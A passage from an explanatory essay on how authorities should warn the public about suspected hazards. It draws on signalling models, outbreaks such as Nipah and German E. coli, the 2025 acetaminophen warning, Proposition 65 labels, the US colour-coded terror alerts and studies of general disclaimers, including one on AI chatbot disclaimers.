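Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails if people cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Say there is a 50% chance that the authority has no study, and it can't prove that it has none, so its silence might be innocent. The authority will publish results up to about 0.59 and keep worse ones secret, and people who hear nothing will put the danger at about 0.59, whatever its true level. If the chance that the authority has a study rises to 90%, the cut-off rises to about 0.76.

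This applies to suspected hazards, since an authority often has no good evidence about them. A slaughterhouse worker in 1988 could not tell whether officials were silent about brain tissue because they knew nothing or because they were worried. One remedy is to announce that an investigation has begun, as the FDA does for drugs. People then know there may be a result and can ask what happened to it.

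### Why a careful message can be a vague one

Sometimes an authority's only evidence is secret intelligence or a professional judgement that outsiders cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed sender can say anything, and the receiver knows that the two have different interests. Messages become less precise as those interests diverge.

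Danger is again measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The public wants its belief to match the truth. The authority wants that belief to be 0.1 below the truth, perhaps because it expects people to overreact, and is worse off the further the belief is from that target. It cannot credibly announce an exact figure. If people took its numbers at face value, it would report a danger of 0.6 as 0.5. They would learn to add 0.1, and it would then report the same danger as 0.4.

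The authority can credibly send two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". People who hear "below 0.7" estimate the danger at 0.35, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above 0.7" estimate it at 0.85. Suppose the danger is exactly 0.7. The authority would like people to believe 0.6, and both messages leave them 0.25 away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the danger is lower, "below 0.7" brings people closer to what the authority wants them to believe, and if it is higher, "above 0.7" does. The authority therefore has no incentive to lie about which side of 0.7 the danger is on, so people can believe it.

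With other biases the same calculation gives:

| How far below the truth the authority wants beliefs to be | Most messages it can credibly send | Where it can draw the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere, so the message tells people nothing |

When an authority is known to prefer calm, people can believe even quite fine distinctions it makes between serious dangers, because it is unlikely to exaggerate. Its reassurances are much vaguer. If a minister known to worry about beef sales says that beef is safe, the danger could be anything from none to fairly substantial.

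The bias can also be upward. The officials who kept the Finnish verdict from the FAA wanted airlines to worry more than the evidence about that call justified. If the upward bias were 0.1, the dividing line would be at 0.3, and the authority's alarms would be the vague messages.

Although the model is simpler than real warnings, with one message and a bias that everybody knows, it shows that an authority can be vague without being lazy or dishonest. Asking the authority to be more precise may achieve little, and reducing its bias would help more. The ministries that dealt with BSE in Britain and Q fever in the Netherlands were also responsible for the farming industry. The Dutch proposal to give the health ministry the final say would have reduced that conflict of interest.

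### Protecting the next warning

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the authority speaks only once, but a real authority has to consider whether people will believe it next time. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020), Saed Alizamir, Francis de Véricourt and Shouqiang Wang model an agency that repeatedly receives early information about possible disasters and decides whether to warn. Its credibility depends on how accurate people think its information is, and they can revise that judgment after each warning or silence, once they see whether a disaster follows.

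The agency does not always tell the truth in this model, even though it wants people to be protected. It plays down some threats when its credibility is low and exaggerates some when its credibility is high. It reports exactly what it knows only when its credibility is in between. In each case it balances the response it wants today against the one it will need later. Some missed warnings and false alarms may therefore be deliberate, although from the outside they would look like ordinary mistakes.

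The model fits storms and epidemics better than a dust suspected of being harmful, because it soon becomes clear whether an agency was right about a storm or an epidemic. An inspector who doesn't expect to find out about the dust for 30 years has less to fear from raising a false alarm but, unfortunately, also from keeping quiet.

### Who should hear first

The people who can remove or check the hazard need full details immediately. At Frankfurt they included the staff who X-rayed the bags, and in the Dutch outbreak they included the local doctors. Software companies get the same early notice when researchers tell them about encryption flaws before telling the public. People told early can often act on a suspicion that is too weak or too technical for a public warning.

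Exposed workers should usually come next, because they tend to encounter a hazard earlier and in larger doses than anyone else. *Seroprevalence and Risk Factors for Coxiella burnetii (Q Fever) Seropositivity*, which tested the blood of people on Dutch dairy goat farms, found that most of the farmers had antibodies to Q fever. Most people in the country never came near an infected goat. Workers can also take precautions that would be no use to the public, such as wetting the grey dust before they sweep it. Since there are relatively few of them, warning them does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. They may also have noticed things that would help the authority find out whether the hazard is real, so an inspector will learn more by asking 30 grinders about their coughs than by asking the whole town.

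The main objection to warning workers privately, raised after Lockerbie, is that the warning will probably leak and everyone else will then wonder what the authority is hiding. Workers may also have families who face some of the same danger. The no double standard rule suggests warning people early only if their exposure or their ability to act is different. The grinders qualify because they breathe far more of the dust than people who live near the factory. The American diplomats in Moscow did not, since a bomb on a Pan Am flight would have killed diplomats and students alike. Nor did the British agriculture ministry's own staff, who received advice on BSE long before abattoir workers did.

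A head start should also be short. Hours or days are enough to brief a shift, answer questions and hand out equipment. A longer delay mostly gives the rumour time to spread. The factory inspector could talk to the grinders at the start of the morning shift, phone the local doctors before lunch, and put the same notice on the inspectorate's website that afternoon.

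## How warnings that name a hazard go wrong

A specific warning can reach the right people at the right time and still do harm. It may name the wrong hazard, make other hazards look safe, hurt the people who take it seriously, or leave them less willing to respond to the next warning.

### Naming the wrong hazard

In September 1998 pig farmers near the Malaysian city of Ipoh began to fall ill with fever, headaches and drowsiness. Japanese encephalitis, a brain disease spread by mosquitoes, was the obvious explanation because it was already common in Malaysia and had caused outbreaks linked to pigs before. When four patients tested positive for antibodies to it, officials declared an outbreak of the disease, according to the review *Nipah virus infection*.

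The authorities vaccinated people and tried to control mosquitoes, but the outbreak grew. By the end of the year there were new clusters 300 km to the south. In March 1999 scientists isolated an unknown virus, later named Nipah virus, from a patient in the village of Sungai Nipah. People were catching it through close contact with infected pigs, so neither the vaccine nor mosquito control could stop it. That same month 11 slaughterhouse workers in Singapore fell ill after handling Malaysian pigs, and one died. The Malaysian outbreak ended after the authorities evacuated the area and culled 1.1 million pigs, 45% of the country's total. *Vaccine Development for Nipah Virus Infection in Pigs* gives a toll of 265 cases and 105 deaths, while other counts go up to 283 cases and 109 deaths.

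Several facts did not fit the official diagnosis:

| | Japanese encephalitis | What happened in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls ill | About 75% of cases are children under 15 | Mostly men who worked with pigs |
| Sick animals | Pigs do not die of severe breathing trouble | Many pigs did |
| Vaccination and mosquito control | Should reduce cases | Cases kept rising |

These clues are easier to see in hindsight. The Japanese encephalitis virus also multiplies in pigs, so pig farmers would be expected to catch it more often than office workers. The small number of sick children was probably the better clue, because mosquitoes bite farmers' children too.

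The first outbreak near Ipoh accounted for only 27 of the patients, according to *Breakdown of a Nonlinear Stochastic Nipah Virus Epidemic Models*. Most of the others fell ill in places the virus reached later, partly because people moved infected pigs between states. Officials could have slowed this spread without identifying the virus, by keeping Japanese encephalitis as the main suspect and adding general precautions, such as wearing gloves and a mask around sick pigs and not moving them. Farmers who had heard only about mosquitoes had little reason to take either precaution.

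In Germany in 2011, much of the harm from naming the wrong hazard fell on people who were never in danger from it. In May an unusual strain of the bacterium *E. coli* began to cause bloody diarrhoea and kidney failure. *Public Health Research Resulting from One of the World’s Largest Outbreaks* reports almost 3,000 cases of gastroenteritis, 855 cases of the kidney complication and 55 deaths. On 25 May two federal agencies warned people not to eat cucumbers, leaf lettuce or tomatoes. A day later, a test found toxin-producing *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain, and officials publicly blamed them. Further tests ruled out any link to the outbreak, as *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak* describes. Investigators began to suspect sprouts on 5 June and confirmed the suspicion five days later. The probable source was a shipment of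 fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

Spanish growers estimated their losses at about €200 million a week, and the European Union set aside €210 million to compensate vegetable growers across Europe.

In both countries, the mistake began with a positive laboratory test. The Malaysian patients had the antibodies, and the cucumbers carried a dangerous kind of *E. coli*, but neither result explained the outbreak. Officials can easily read too much into a test that confirms what everyone already suspects, so they should check whether it also explains who is falling ill.

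The German authorities could also have named the food only as precisely as their evidence allowed. Their investigation of patients pointed to salad, but the evidence against one country's cucumbers depended on an unfinished test. A warning about all raw salad vegetables would have covered the sprouts, although it would have hurt more growers. Cooking is a general precaution that works whichever vegetable is contaminated. Hand-washing helps too, because patients also infected people at home. *Outbreaks of virulent diarrheagenic Escherichia coli* reports that when the authorities later warned against sprouts, they gave hygiene advice to patients and their carers.

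### Why unnamed hazards look safe

The warning of 25 May listed three vegetables but not sprouts, so someone who replaced the lettuce in a sandwich with sprouts would have been following the advice. Naming some foods as risky can imply that the others are safe. This effect is hard to study in a real outbreak, but psychologists have measured something similar with news headlines.

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no labels. For the rest, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. In a second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each headline, and the researchers stamped "FALSE" across three-quarters of the false ones.

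| False headlines | Average accuracy rating, from 0 to 1 | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees any labels | 0.220 | 29.8% |
| Labelled | 0.187 | 16.1% |
| Unlabelled, but seen alongside labelled ones | 0.229 | 36.2% |

The labels worked on the headlines that carried them, but made the other false headlines more believable. The increase in belief was tiny, though the effect on sharing was larger. Adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines eliminated the effect and even reversed it slightly, presumably because people could now tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

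This is a reasonable way to think. Suppose a shopper believes that each vegetable on a stall has a 20% chance of being contaminated, and that the authorities have accurately tested half of them and named every bad one. The shopper would then expect 80% of the vegetables to be clean and 10% to be contaminated but untested, so the chance that an unnamed one is contaminated is 10 in 90, or about 11%. If the shopper believes that the authorities tested nine-tenths of the vegetables, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the authorities tested only the cucumbers, the true chance for every other vegetable is still 20%.

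The experiments on news headlines are only indirect evidence about physical hazards. The effect could be stronger for food or chemicals, because people have more reason to think that a regulator has checked every vegetable than that somebody has checked every story on Facebook. It could also be weaker, because most people have almost no suspicion of a carrot to begin with, and halving a tiny suspicion makes little difference. Implied safety is therefore most dangerous when people are already worried and the named hazard has an obvious substitute. Sheep's eyes were the substitute in British classrooms after the 1992 warning about cows' eyes.

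Following the example of the "TRUE" stamps, an authority can remedy this by listing what it has checked and cleared, and saying that it has not checked the rest. The factory inspector could add to the notice about the grey dust, "We have not examined the other materials in this hall." If people are likely to switch to something harmful, the warning should name the harmful substitute too.

### Symptoms caused by the warning

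People who expect something to make them ill may start to feel ill. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (Crichton, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) argues that this *nocebo response* explains many complaints from people who live near wind farms. These residents blame infrasound, which is sound too low to hear.

*Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?*, an earlier paper by Crichton, Dodd and colleagues, tested the idea on 54 students in New Zealand. Half watched television footage of people who said wind farms had made them ill, and the other half watched experts explain that infrasound would not cause symptoms. Each student then sat in a listening room for ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence, and was told both were infrasound. The experimenter did not know which was which.

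Students who saw the alarming video reported about two more symptoms than before, out of a list of 24, whether or not the infrasound was on. The other group's symptoms hardly changed. The alarmed students mostly reported symptoms that the researchers had listed as typical of infrasound, such as headaches and dizziness, rather than sore joints or a stiff back.

Even before the sound began, the students reported about six symptoms on average. Healthy people have many minor aches and sensations, and a warning gives them something to blame. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the students felt worse or were only more inclined to report symptoms. The video was much more emotional than most official notices, so a plain warning may have a smaller effect.

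A warning can also produce reports that seem to confirm it. The evidence against the dust is four coughs. If ten grinders report a cough a month after the notice goes up, the factory inspector cannot tell whether the dust is doing more damage or the notice has made people pay attention to their throats.

Before putting up the notice, the inspector should ask everyone about their symptoms, including workers in other halls who never touch the dust. This can be done in a morning. Chest X-rays would also help, because expecting to be ill does not cause lung scarring. The notice should mention only symptoms that call for action, such as a cough that lasts for weeks, rather than a long list of common ailments.

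Reassurance may also help. One of the researchers reported in The Conversation that positive messages about wind farms could improve how healthy people felt. An inspector who suspects the dust is dangerous cannot honestly call it harmless, but can tell the grinders how much of it a fitted respirator keeps out.

### The acetaminophen warning

A warning can also harm people by persuading them to give up something they need. On 22 September 2025 the US government warned that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy might cause autism in children. Acetaminophen, also called paracetamol and sold as Tylenol, is the standard treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy.

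Americans heard two versions of the warning that day. At a White House briefing, President Donald Trump told pregnant women not to take the drug and to "fight like hell not to take it", as Straight Arrow News' *How Trump’s warnings shifted ER Tylenol prescriptions for pregnant women* reported. The head of the FDA sent doctors a much milder letter, which Makary (2025) reproduced in full in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*. It said that many studies had found an association but that "a causal relationship has not been established", and that other studies disagreed. It asked doctors to consider minimising the drug for routine low-grade fevers.

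The suspicion had some basis. A 2025 review covered 46 studies of acetaminophen and conditions such as autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), of which 27 found a higher risk, nine found no association and four found a lower risk. But women take acetaminophen because they are ill, and researchers cannot tell from medical records whether a fever or the drug taken for it is connected to a child's later health (Fortune, 2025). Autism also runs in families, so parents' genes could affect both how often a mother takes painkillers and whether her child is autistic.

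Comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not the other can reduce this problem, because siblings share a home and many of their genes. D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, combined such comparisons and found essentially no difference in autism. The odds were 0.98 times as high with the drug as without it, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.93 to 1.03. However, one Swedish study supplied 97% of the weight in this result, and comparing siblings cannot remove differences between the two pregnancies, such as a fever in only one.

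Later work has mostly agreed. A Danish study of 1.5 million children found no effect on autism (ABC News, *Tylenol during pregnancy has no link to autism, large study finds*, 2026). *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported another reassuring sibling comparison. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) covered a review in which the apparent risks shrank in the best studies, although small associations remained in some analyses. The drug probably does not cause autism, and if it has any effect, it is small. The Swedish study came out in 2024, so much of the reason for doubt was available before the briefing.

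Emergency rooms ordered less acetaminophen for pregnant women soon after the warning. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett compared orders with the number expected from earlier trends. Over the following 11 weeks, orders for pregnant women were about 10% lower than expected, with a low of 20% below in the third week, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Orders for women who were not pregnant did not change, which makes the warning the most likely explanation. By the end of the period, orders for pregnant women had returned to their earlier level.

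The study covers only emergency rooms, but most people buy acetaminophen without a prescription and take it at home. It does not show how many women went without it there, or whether anyone was harmed. Doctors interviewed in *Many women and doctors dismiss Trump's Tylenol claim* (Howard, 2026) said that patients' worries had faded, in one practice within about a week. They also warned that untreated fever raises the risk of miscarriage and birth defects. In the earlier formula, that danger is part of X, the harm done by naming a hazard, and it can easily outweigh the benefit of avoiding a small and doubtful risk.

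The FDA anticipated some of these problems. In its press release, it pointed out that high fevers can endanger the child and that aspirin and ibuprofen are known to harm the fetus. This guarded against the inference that ibuprofen, the obvious substitute, is safe. The letter to doctors was a fairly good specific warning, though it is debatable whether the evidence justified it.

But few pregnant women read letters to doctors, and they were much more likely to see the president on television or a video about the announcement. Researchers examined 53 TikTok videos posted soon afterwards and found that the misleading ones drew more than half of the views, according to HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026).

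An authority should be especially careful when the precaution is to stop doing something useful. A grinder who wears a respirator needlessly loses some comfort, while a pregnant woman who refuses acetaminophen may be left with a dangerous fever. The authority should therefore state when to keep taking the drug as prominently as it states the suspicion. Everyone who will speak in public also needs to agree on the wording first. A short version for television might have been, "Some studies have found a link with autism, and better ones have not. If you have a high fever, treat it, and ask your doctor about regular use."

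### False alarms and the next warning

If the acetaminophen warning proves to be a false alarm, people may take less notice of the next warning. Laboratory experiments suggest they would, but evidence from real emergencies is less clear.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants at the University of Washington decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that there were 354 participants and that false alarms had a moderate effect on whether they followed the advice. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. People made better decisions when the forecast included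 the probability of freezing.

The tornado survey by Lim and colleagues found no such effect, but Simmons and Sutter's figures on deaths suggest there is one. The field evidence therefore does not show that false alarms are harmless, though it does suggest that ordinary people tolerate them better than laboratory participants do.

Feedback is probably part of the explanation. The participants made many decisions in one sitting and found out after each one whether the advice had been right. Real tornado warnings may be months apart, and a resident may never learn whether a tornado touched down on the other side of the county. Someone who hears that one did may think of the warning as a near miss. The official false-alarm rate may therefore be only weakly related to the rate people believe they have experienced.

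The participants had only a forecast and a computer's advice, whereas people in a real storm can also look at the sky, turn on the television or call a neighbour.

The burden of responding also differs. Salting roads uses up a budget, while sheltering from a tornado may mean ten minutes in a hallway. By the cost-loss rule, people who can easily take a precaution that might save their lives should keep responding even to a source that is usually wrong. At the US false-alarm rate, a tornado warning means about a one-in-four chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. If the chance for any one house is a hundredth of that, or 1 in 400, spending ten minutes in a hallway is still worthwhile.

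Workers may tire of warnings about a slow hazard like the grey dust if nobody ever confirms or withdraws them, even though the workers cannot count false alarms. Signs of this include old notices that nobody has updated and workers who no longer ask questions about new ones. This fatigue is more likely when the precaution is expensive or uncomfortable, such as wearing a respirator on a hot day.

The most promising remedy is to state the probability, or at least the strength of the evidence, in the warning. If the dust turns out to be harmless, a grinder who read "We suspect" has less reason to feel deceived than one who read "This dust destroys your lungs." *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) similarly suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, rather than as firm predictions. If an alarm proves false, officials should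 explain why they raised it, according to *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*.

People can accept even a very expensive false alarm. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, but the major eruption they feared never came. According to the volcano paper, the evacuation was judged justified in later assessments, whereas the failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

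## How generic warnings go wrong

An authority that issues a generic warning cannot blame the wrong vegetable or virus, but the warning can still fail. People may stop noticing it, or notice it and not know what to do. It can also make them doubt things that are sound. These failures are harder to spot than those of a specific warning because nobody can prove a generic warning false.

### Warnings on everything

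California has been changing the wording of its Proposition 65 warnings for decades, and twice it has had to add the name of the chemical:

| Standard wording | In use from | Length | Names a chemical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1988 | 20 words | No |
| Full-length | 2018 | 26–44 words | Yes |
| Old short form | 2018 | 2–5 words | No |
| New short form | 2025 | 8–14 words | At least one |

The state meant the old short form for very small packages, but companies soon printed "WARNING: Cancer and Reproductive Harm" on much larger products, including kitchen appliances. Shoppers couldn't tell from it which chemical was involved, how much of it there was, or how it might get into their bodies. The short form also gave no evidence for the warning, whereas the labels judges had objected to in the compelled-speech cases made weak evidence look strong.

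Companies overuse these warnings mainly because they fear lawsuits. In 2018 they paid a record $35 million in 829 settlements, or about $42,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). If adding a warning to a product's packaging costs $1,000, a company following the cost-loss rule would add it whenever the chance of a lawsuit is above about 2.4%, whether or not the product contains anything harmful. The state discourages needless warnings but does not fine anyone for them.

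The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) from OEHHA, the state agency that runs the scheme, describes companies and trade groups admitting that they use the short-form warning to avoid litigation, whether or not they know of any significant exposure. Makers of heating and cooling equipment had a practical excuse, because they buy thousands of parts from suppliers and often do not know what is in them.

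An invented example shows what this does to the warning. Say that one product in ten exposes its buyers to a harmful amount of a chemical, and that all of those products carry the label. What a shopper can learn from the label depends on how many harmless products carry it too:

| Harmless products with the label | Chance that a labelled product is harmful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 12% |
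| 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the shopper learns nothing from the warning. An authority can check for this by testing a sample of products with the warning and a sample without it. If products in both samples are about equally likely to be harmful, the warning doesn't help shoppers identify harmful products. California would have difficulty running this test because no public agency even verifies how many warnings companies post.

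There is less evidence on whether shoppers notice the warnings. OEHHA counted 310 inquiries from consumers through its website in April 2023. It judged that 84 were about the short form and another 122 could have been about either form. A woman who had bought a lunch bag asked, "Will airing it out be sufficient?" Another customer had asked a dishwasher's manufacturer which chemical was responsible, and the manufacturer did not know. These people were clearly confused, but they had all noticed a warning, so the tally does not measure how many others did not notice one.

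The best evidence for naming the chemical is the UC Davis Extension Collaboration Center's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015), a survey of 1,527 people in the waiting areas of 19 motor vehicle offices. Participants saw two warnings side by side, and 66% found the one that named chemicals more helpful. Oddly, this preference was unrelated to their familiarity with chemicals such as lead and mercury. They may have preferred that warning partly because the names made it look more informative, although a shopper can at least search for a name.

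The survey measured which warning people preferred when shown both. It did not test whether they would notice either one on a shelf, understand it or put the product back. Industry groups asked OEHHA to study attention and understanding before changing the rule, but OEHHA declined because it thought another study was unlikely to give a significantly different result. The request was reasonable, although the groups had an obvious interest in delay.

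Since 1 January 2025, companies have had to name at least one chemical to get the legal protection of the new short-form warning. If the warning covers both cancer and reproductive harm, it must name a chemical for each, unless the same one causes both. Companies can keep using the old short form until 1 January 2028 and never have to relabel products made and labelled before then, according to the National Law Review. Shoppers may therefore still find warnings without a named chemical on slow-selling goods well into the 2030s.

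The new rule might make warnings somewhat more informative, because a company now has to find out what it is warning about. But OEHHA decided not to make companies name every listed chemical in a product, because it thought the labels would be unwieldy and confusing. A shopper who reads "lead" may therefore infer that lead is the only problem.

Proposition 65 may also protect people who never read a label. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They’re Quietly Dropping Them* reports on a study suggesting that companies remove listed chemicals to avoid printing the warning, which also benefits people outside California. This is probably the strongest defence of the law, but it applies less to the old short form, since a company that can print two words without investigating its product has little reason to change the recipe.

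### Colours without instructions

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism. Green meant low risk, blue general, yellow significant, orange high and red severe. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that each colour combined the probability of an attack with how bad it would be. Orange could therefore mean a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophe, and people might prepare differently for each.

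The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over the system in 2003, could set a colour for one region or industry, but by mid-2004 every colour it had set applied to the whole country. The national level had gone from yellow to orange and back five times and had never dropped to blue or green.

A yellow or orange alert gave ordinary people very little to do. DHS's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (August 2009) put the country at yellow and all flights at orange. It advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit and a family plan, look around them and report anything suspicious. An emergency kit is a good idea at any alert level. The Worldwide Caution has the same weakness, since travellers can hardly tell whether they are exercising "increased caution".

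Even the officials who had to respond were often left guessing. GAO sent questionnaires to federal agencies and to the states and territories about three orange alerts in 2003. The figures below are for the states and territories, 42 of which answered about what they had received and 41 about what would have helped:

| Information | Received in March 2003 | Received in December 2003 | Would have helped in December 2003 |
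|---|---|---|---|
| General information on the threat | 35 | 37 | Not listed |
| Region or industry under threat | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| Site or event under threat | 8 | 15 | 34 |
| Timing | 6 | 17 | 32 |
| How to prevent an attack | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| How to respond to one | 8 | 10 | 29 |

DHS was clearly improving, but in December most states still did not know which sites were under threat or when. One federal agency responded by increasing security at all its buildings. Another kept its orange-alert measures in place for an extra week because nobody had told it whether Washington was still on heightened alert. Of 24 agencies, 16 learned of at least one change in the alert colour from the media before they heard from DHS.

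The government had some good reasons to be vague. GAO acknowledged that terrorists might change their target after a specific public warning, that general anxiety could spread to people who were not at risk, and that the government sometimes had no details to give. DHS also said it gave details privately to officials who were at risk and able to act. Some states that received no details may therefore not have been at risk, but they could not tell this from an orange alert.

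In 2009 a task force of mayors, governors, police chiefs and security experts reviewed the system. Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*, a copy of the task force's executive summary, describes public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The Associated Press (2009) reported that officials had last changed an alert level in 2006, when they raised the aviation level from yellow to red and then lowered it to orange.

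The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records an exchange about the current alert colour at the meeting that approved the review. Council member Harold Schaitberger thought that New York and Washington had been at orange since the 2001 attacks, while the chairman, Judge William Webster, thought that most of the country was still at yellow. Both may have been right, but if a government's own advisers are unsure of the current colour, commuters are unlikely to know it.

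The task force found that the colours had worked better for institutions than for the public. Police forces, fire departments and companies had written plans for each level, so they knew what to do when the level was "orange", but the public had no such plans. An authority can therefore use a generic signal with people who have agreed in advance what it means, although the GAO survey shows that even they wanted more detail.

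The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but all wanted substantial reform. They recommended that alerts cover only the region and industry under threat, and describe the type of threat, the credibility of the source and what people could do. They also recommended that an alert lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, because officials found it easier to raise the level than to lower it.

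In 2011 DHS replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System and promised that alerts would contain information specific to the threat. An "imminent" alert was for a credible, specific and impending attack, and an "elevated" alert was for a credible threat with only general information about its time and place.

Four years later, DHS had not issued a single alert of either kind. It explained in its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* that no threat had met the required level, and it added a third type of message, the bulletin, for broader trends. The reformers had ended the government's constant warnings, but DHS ended up bringing back a more informative kind of generic warning.

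An authority can easily check a warning for this second fault before sending it. It can show a draft to ten people who might be exposed and ask what they would do tomorrow that they did not do today. If they don't know, or give ten different answers, the draft needs an instruction. If the warning uses a scale, the authority can also compare the advice at each level, since levels with the same advice could be merged.

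### Doubt about true things

A general warning can also work too well. Clayton and colleagues tested this in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020) by asking about 3,000 Americans to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some of them first read a general warning about misleading stories on social media. Some saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on individual false headlines.

In Clayton's experiment, people who saw no warning rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time. A "Disputed" tag cut this to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag cut it to 16%. The general warning modestly reduced belief in false headlines, but also in true ones. The tags did not affect belief in true headlines or make untagged false ones more believable. Pennycook and colleagues did find that tags made untagged false headlines more believable, which is called the implied truth effect, but the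 effect on belief was so small that Clayton's smaller experiment could easily have missed it.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people saying things they never said. In the two online experiments of *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), some participants read a warning before watching political videos. The warning made them more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at telling real videos from fake ones. A politician filmed saying something damaging could take advantage of this by calling the recording a deepfake.

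The harm a general warning does depends on how common false headlines are. Suppose someone reads 100 headlines, of which 90 are true and ten are false, and a general warning lowers belief in both kinds by five percentage points. On average, the reader now rejects 4.5 more true headlines and 0.5 more false ones. The warning is worth giving only if believing a false headline does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one. A tag that lowered belief in only the false headlines by ten points would stop the reader from believing one of them, on average, without affecting belief in the other 90. The general warning would work very well in a spam folder, where nearly everything is false.

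Measuring only whether people have become more suspicious will not reveal this failure. A proper test includes true items as well as false ones, or safe products as well as dangerous ones, and checks whether the gap between people's ratings of the two has widened. Like the implied truth experiments, these studies did not test physical hazards, but a warning that "some vegetables" are contaminated could plausibly put people off the safe ones too.

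### Disclaimers that look honest

Many AI chatbots display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. The notice is the same whether the user has asked for a capital city or a drug dose, so it doesn't help the user tell which answers are riskier to rely on, just as a warning label on every product in a shop wouldn't help customers tell which products are more dangerous.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimers on short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The 52 participants each read about ten texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Across the 378 usable ratings, the disclaimer's average influence was almost the same for AI (3.24), finance (3.27) and medicine (3.23). Only the AI disclaimer mentioned possible inaccuracy, but it made people no more cautious than a routine line such as "This is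 general information, not financial advice."

Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One commented that the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. It would be strange for a warning to raise trust, and Wiedemann and colleagues found the opposite with human experts, who seemed less competent when they admitted doubt. But the evidence that the disclaimer raised trust is a handful of written comments, not a measured increase.

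The main measure is also seriously flawed, because participants reported being moderately influenced by disclaimers that were not there. About a quarter of the ratings were for texts without a disclaimer, and the average influence rating for these was 3.12. A bold disclaimer at the end scored 3.40, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what a real disclaimer does. The participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and nobody tracked whether they had read the disclaimers or would have checked the facts.

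A better experiment would give people both correct and incorrect chatbot answers and record which ones they check. A disclaimer helps if they check more of the wrong answers without spending much more time on the right ones. Todkar suggests tying warnings to particular claims, which would show users that the chatbot's confidence is higher for, say, a capital city than for a dose. That works only if the software can identify which of its claims are doubtful.

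### When a general message is enough

General advice works well when one precaution covers many hazards. British pupils who washed their hands after dissecting a cow's eye protected themselves from ordinary bacteria and perhaps from BSE. In such cases, D in the earlier formula is close to zero because naming the hazard would prevent little extra harm. The same advice was much less useful to a slaughterman facing a spray of brain tissue, so a general sheet on animal diseases served him badly.

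An authority may have to issue a generic warning because it knows that something is wrong but not what. The warning should then say that the cause is unknown. Otherwise people will assume it is the most familiar disease, as Malaysian officials did in the Nipah outbreak.

A general message is also more likely to get attention if it is new and people can see what prompted it. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued on 22 June after American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, described a heightened threat across the United States. The warning was broad, but it gave the conflict with Iran as its reason and 22 September as its expiry date, so it was clearly temporary, unlike the standing yellow alert. It is unclear how many people changed their behaviour because of it.

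Temporary warnings need somebody to renew them. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the system's website had not been updated since 17 February because federal funding had lapsed. There was still no new bulletin on 1 March, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article by a former intelligence official. Visitors could not tell whether the bulletin was missing because the government saw no particular danger or because no staff were available to write one.

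If the factory inspector had heard the coughs but not yet looked at the dust, a general notice would be the right one to post:

> Four people in this hall have a cough that will not go away, and we do not yet know why. Wear a fitted respirator while you work here. We will tell you what we have found on 1 March, and replace this notice. (The Factory Inspectorate)

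## Stating the uncertainty and correcting the warning later

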